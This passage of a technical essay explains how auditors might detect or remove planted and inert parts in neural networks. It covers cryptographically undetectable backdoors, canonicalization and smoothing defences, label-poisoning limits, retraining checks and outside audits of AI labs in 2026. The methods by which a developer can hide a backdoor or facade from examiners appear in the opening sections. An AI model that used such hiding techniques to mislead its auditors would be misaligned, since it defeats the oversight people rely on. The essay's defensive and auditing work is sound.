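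Goldwasser and colleagues describe a construction that works on any classifier. It adds a sub-network that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The sub-network controls the output only when the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered and original models differ, even with access to the weights. But the researchers did not try to hide the sub-network from someone who reads the weights.

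The other constructions do hide the backdoor from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. They cover networks with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. The developer runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For every test D that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 when it finds a model suspicious,

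|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(altered model) = 1]| is negligible

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The honest and altered weights are statistically so close that no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. The theorem has three conditions:

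- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The developer gains a secret way to make a large change to any input while hardly changing the output. Current language models train their first layers, so this theorem does not cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even the honest models in it must contain scrambled circuits. They also mention a 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers, so the range of models covered is growing.

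### What carries over to inert parts

These theorems concern backdoors, whereas an auditor can delete an inert part without loss.

In the signature construction, the added sub-network would look inert on every input that an auditor without the key could find. The auditor could not prove that it was inert, and in fact it is not. Deleting it would still remove the backdoor and leave normal behaviour unchanged, even if the auditor did not understand what it did. The constructions that hide from an examiner with the weights have no surplus part to delete, because the network also uses the altered random numbers for its ordinary computation.

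The definition of undetectability also rules out any hidden part that noticeably shifts a diagnostic the auditor can compute efficiently. Suppose the first word received over half the attribution in 99% of models with a hidden part but in only 1% of honestly trained ones. If a test computes this share and outputs 1 when it is over half, its probability of outputting 1 differs by 0.98 between the two groups, and the definition allows only a negligible difference.

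To use this argument, the auditor needs to know what honest training on the same data would produce. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether a low attribution score for gender pronouns comes from a facade or from a fair model. Even with that knowledge, the auditor learns only that something in the model is unusual. Finding the part responsible may still be hard, as the results on equivalence checking showed.

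### Hardness results from 2026

In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks on problems that researchers had believed were hard, so it is worth checking whether the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues still hold.

One of their hidden backdoors relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of certain lattices. Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind those systems. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks that use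 OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these also apply to structured lattices and do not run in polynomial time. Neither result undermines the backdoor's proof, because the proof uses arbitrary lattices.

The hidden backdoor for ReLU networks relies on the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, that someone has added to a random graph of n points. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than √n, despite decades of effort. The undetectability result of Bogdanov and colleagues needs no hardness assumption. They use one only to show that nobody else can find equally strong examples.

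### Removing a part without finding it

An auditor who cannot detect a planted part may still be able to remove its effect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The approach starts from an older idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose an addition program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this many times and take the most common result, which is almost certainly correct, without knowing which inputs cause errors.

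The same approach works on a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the true rule is 2x + 1, and the developer has changed the model's answer at x = 0 from 1 to 9. The auditor queries two other points, gets 2 at x = 0.5 and 2.6 at x = 0.8, and extends the line through them back to x = 0, which gives the original answer of 1. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against a few bad answers.

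Goldwasser and colleagues call the guarantee canonicalization. Whatever model the developer supplies, the procedure returns essentially the same answers as a clean model that the defender defined independently. The procedure needs only the supplied model's outputs and makes no security assumption about that model. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.

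The restrictions are severe:

- The correct answers must be close to a function of a suitable type, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree.
- The defender must know the distribution of the inputs, and several of the proofs require it to be uniform.
- For linear functions with n inputs, the basic method can multiply errors by about n.
- The procedure must take less work than training a new model, or it has no purpose.

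Nobody has shown that a language model's tasks meet these conditions. The procedure also produces new answers or a new model, so, like distillation, it cannot show what happens inside the original. But exactly inert parts do not affect its results, because two models with identical outputs give identical results.

An auditor who wants to study the original network can instead apply a fixed transformation to every model before measuring it, without first suspecting that it has been altered. For example, the auditor can merge proportional units, as CANON does, or train probes on W_out·h rather than h.

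For gradients, a suitable transformation is smoothing, which replaces the model's output at x with its average over many inputs x + z, where z is random noise. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this as a defence against backdoors, and warn that it fails if the developer can use changes larger than the noise. For inert parts, there is a useful limit. If a part never changes the output by more than ε, and z follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the slope of the smoothed part is at most

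√(2/π) · ε/σ ≈ 0.8·ε/σ

For the term 0.01·sin(1000·x2) and σ = 0.1, the maximum slope falls from 10 to at most 0.08. The same limit would apply to a part of any other shape.

SmoothGrad estimates this smoothed slope, but the facade still distorted its results. The noise may have been too small, or there may have been too few noisy copies. For the sine term, an average over 100 copies still has a typical error of about 0.7, and reducing this to 0.08 takes about 7,800 copies. The facade's scores may also have varied more on noisy embeddings than on real text, in which case the limit with the original ε would not apply. An auditor can check all three explanations.

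### What more access adds

An auditor who has the training code and data can retrain a small version of the model and check whether the suspicious part reappears. Code and data are not enough by themselves, because some constructions tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the auditor supplies the random numbers, the developer proves that they were sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Proving that training followed the agreed procedure takes considerably more work than the training itself.

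Training records can also rule out some threats. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The paper proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule with any training procedure that could teach it to the model. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. The theorem does not cover a developer who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers. Good records could show whether the developer did either.

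Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when a part appeared. Ordinary training changes weights in many small steps, so if a working sub-network is missing from one checkpoint and complete in the next, the developer should be able to explain why. A developer could alter old checkpoints, so they are better evidence if an outsider recorded a fingerprint of each one when it was saved.

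A reference model shows what the network looked like before a suspected change, which is why Yan and colleagues needed one to restore their watermarks.

An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the network can add a known part and check that the tests find it. Fine-tuning is less reliable for removing parts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size, one layer deeper, that gradient descent cannot change. Such a network would be easy to detect, because its weights would stay exactly the same when the auditor trained it toward deliberately wrong answers, whereas an ordinary network's weights would change.

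The auditor needs proof that the weights they examined are the ones in use. Comparing outputs cannot prove this, because adding or removing dummy neurons changes no output. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, can show that two files are identical. Someone the auditor trusts still has to confirm that the servers load that file.

### What auditors received in 2026

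Public documents from 2026 mostly describe access to reports and test results. In March, the evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, along with other material. METR also used public evidence, including the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests), outside research and METR's own measurements of the model's abilities.

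Anthropic again provided non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. These reviews include an appendix on METR's methods, so readers can judge the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on AI agents that work inside the companies. It includes a statement on whether redacted information mattered to the conclusions.

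Unredacted reports help an auditor judge a developer's argument, but to delete part of a model and repeat a measurement, the auditor needs the weights or a controlled way to run experiments on them.

Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, must hire an external auditor by 31 December. They met officials from the administration's AI task force in December, The Jerusalem Post reported. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each must also form an internal safety team by the same date, but there is no penalty for missing it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors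 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The hiring deadline does not specify what auditors may examine, so their access to weights, checkpoints and training records will depend on their contracts or on the January standards.

### Judging intent

An auditor who finds an inert part that distorts a diagnostic has shown that the model doesn't need that part, but not that anyone planted it, because ordinary training also produces such parts.

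The strength of the evidence depends on how often clean models contain a similar part. If tampering is rare, most flagged models may be clean, as with the TrojAI detectors, unless such parts are even rarer in clean models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted part and a test flags 90% of those. If it also flags one clean model in 100,000, about 99% of flagged models contain a planted part. The auditor should therefore measure how often the test flags clean models before accusing anyone.

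Exact relationships between weights are stronger evidence than a large diagnostic share because training rarely produces them, but they can still have innocent causes. Pruning sets some weights to exactly zero, and some developers enlarge a network during training by copying its units, which produces units very similar to split neurons.

The auditor can get more direct evidence by retraining the model with the stated procedure and new random seeds. If the part appears again, ordinary training is enough to explain it. If it never appears, the developer is more likely to have planted it, though some natural features also vary between runs, as the super experts in the Qwen models did.

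A part of the network that inflates the score of a punctuation mark is less suspicious than one that hides the model's use of gender. A distortion should also raise more suspicion if it affects only the diagnostics that the auditor announced in advance. The developer's code, experiment logs and internal messages can show whether someone trained the model on a goal that involved those diagnostics. Such training may still be innocent, since some researchers train models to have smaller gradients or more consistent explanations.

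Evidence that the part was planted also doesn't show who planted it or why. A supplier may have added it before the developer received the model. An owner may have added it to prove that a copy is theirs, a use that Bogdanov and colleagues propose for their own backdoor. The best evidence of intent to mislead would be a record showing that the developer knew how the part affected the measurement and gave the auditor the model without mentioning it.
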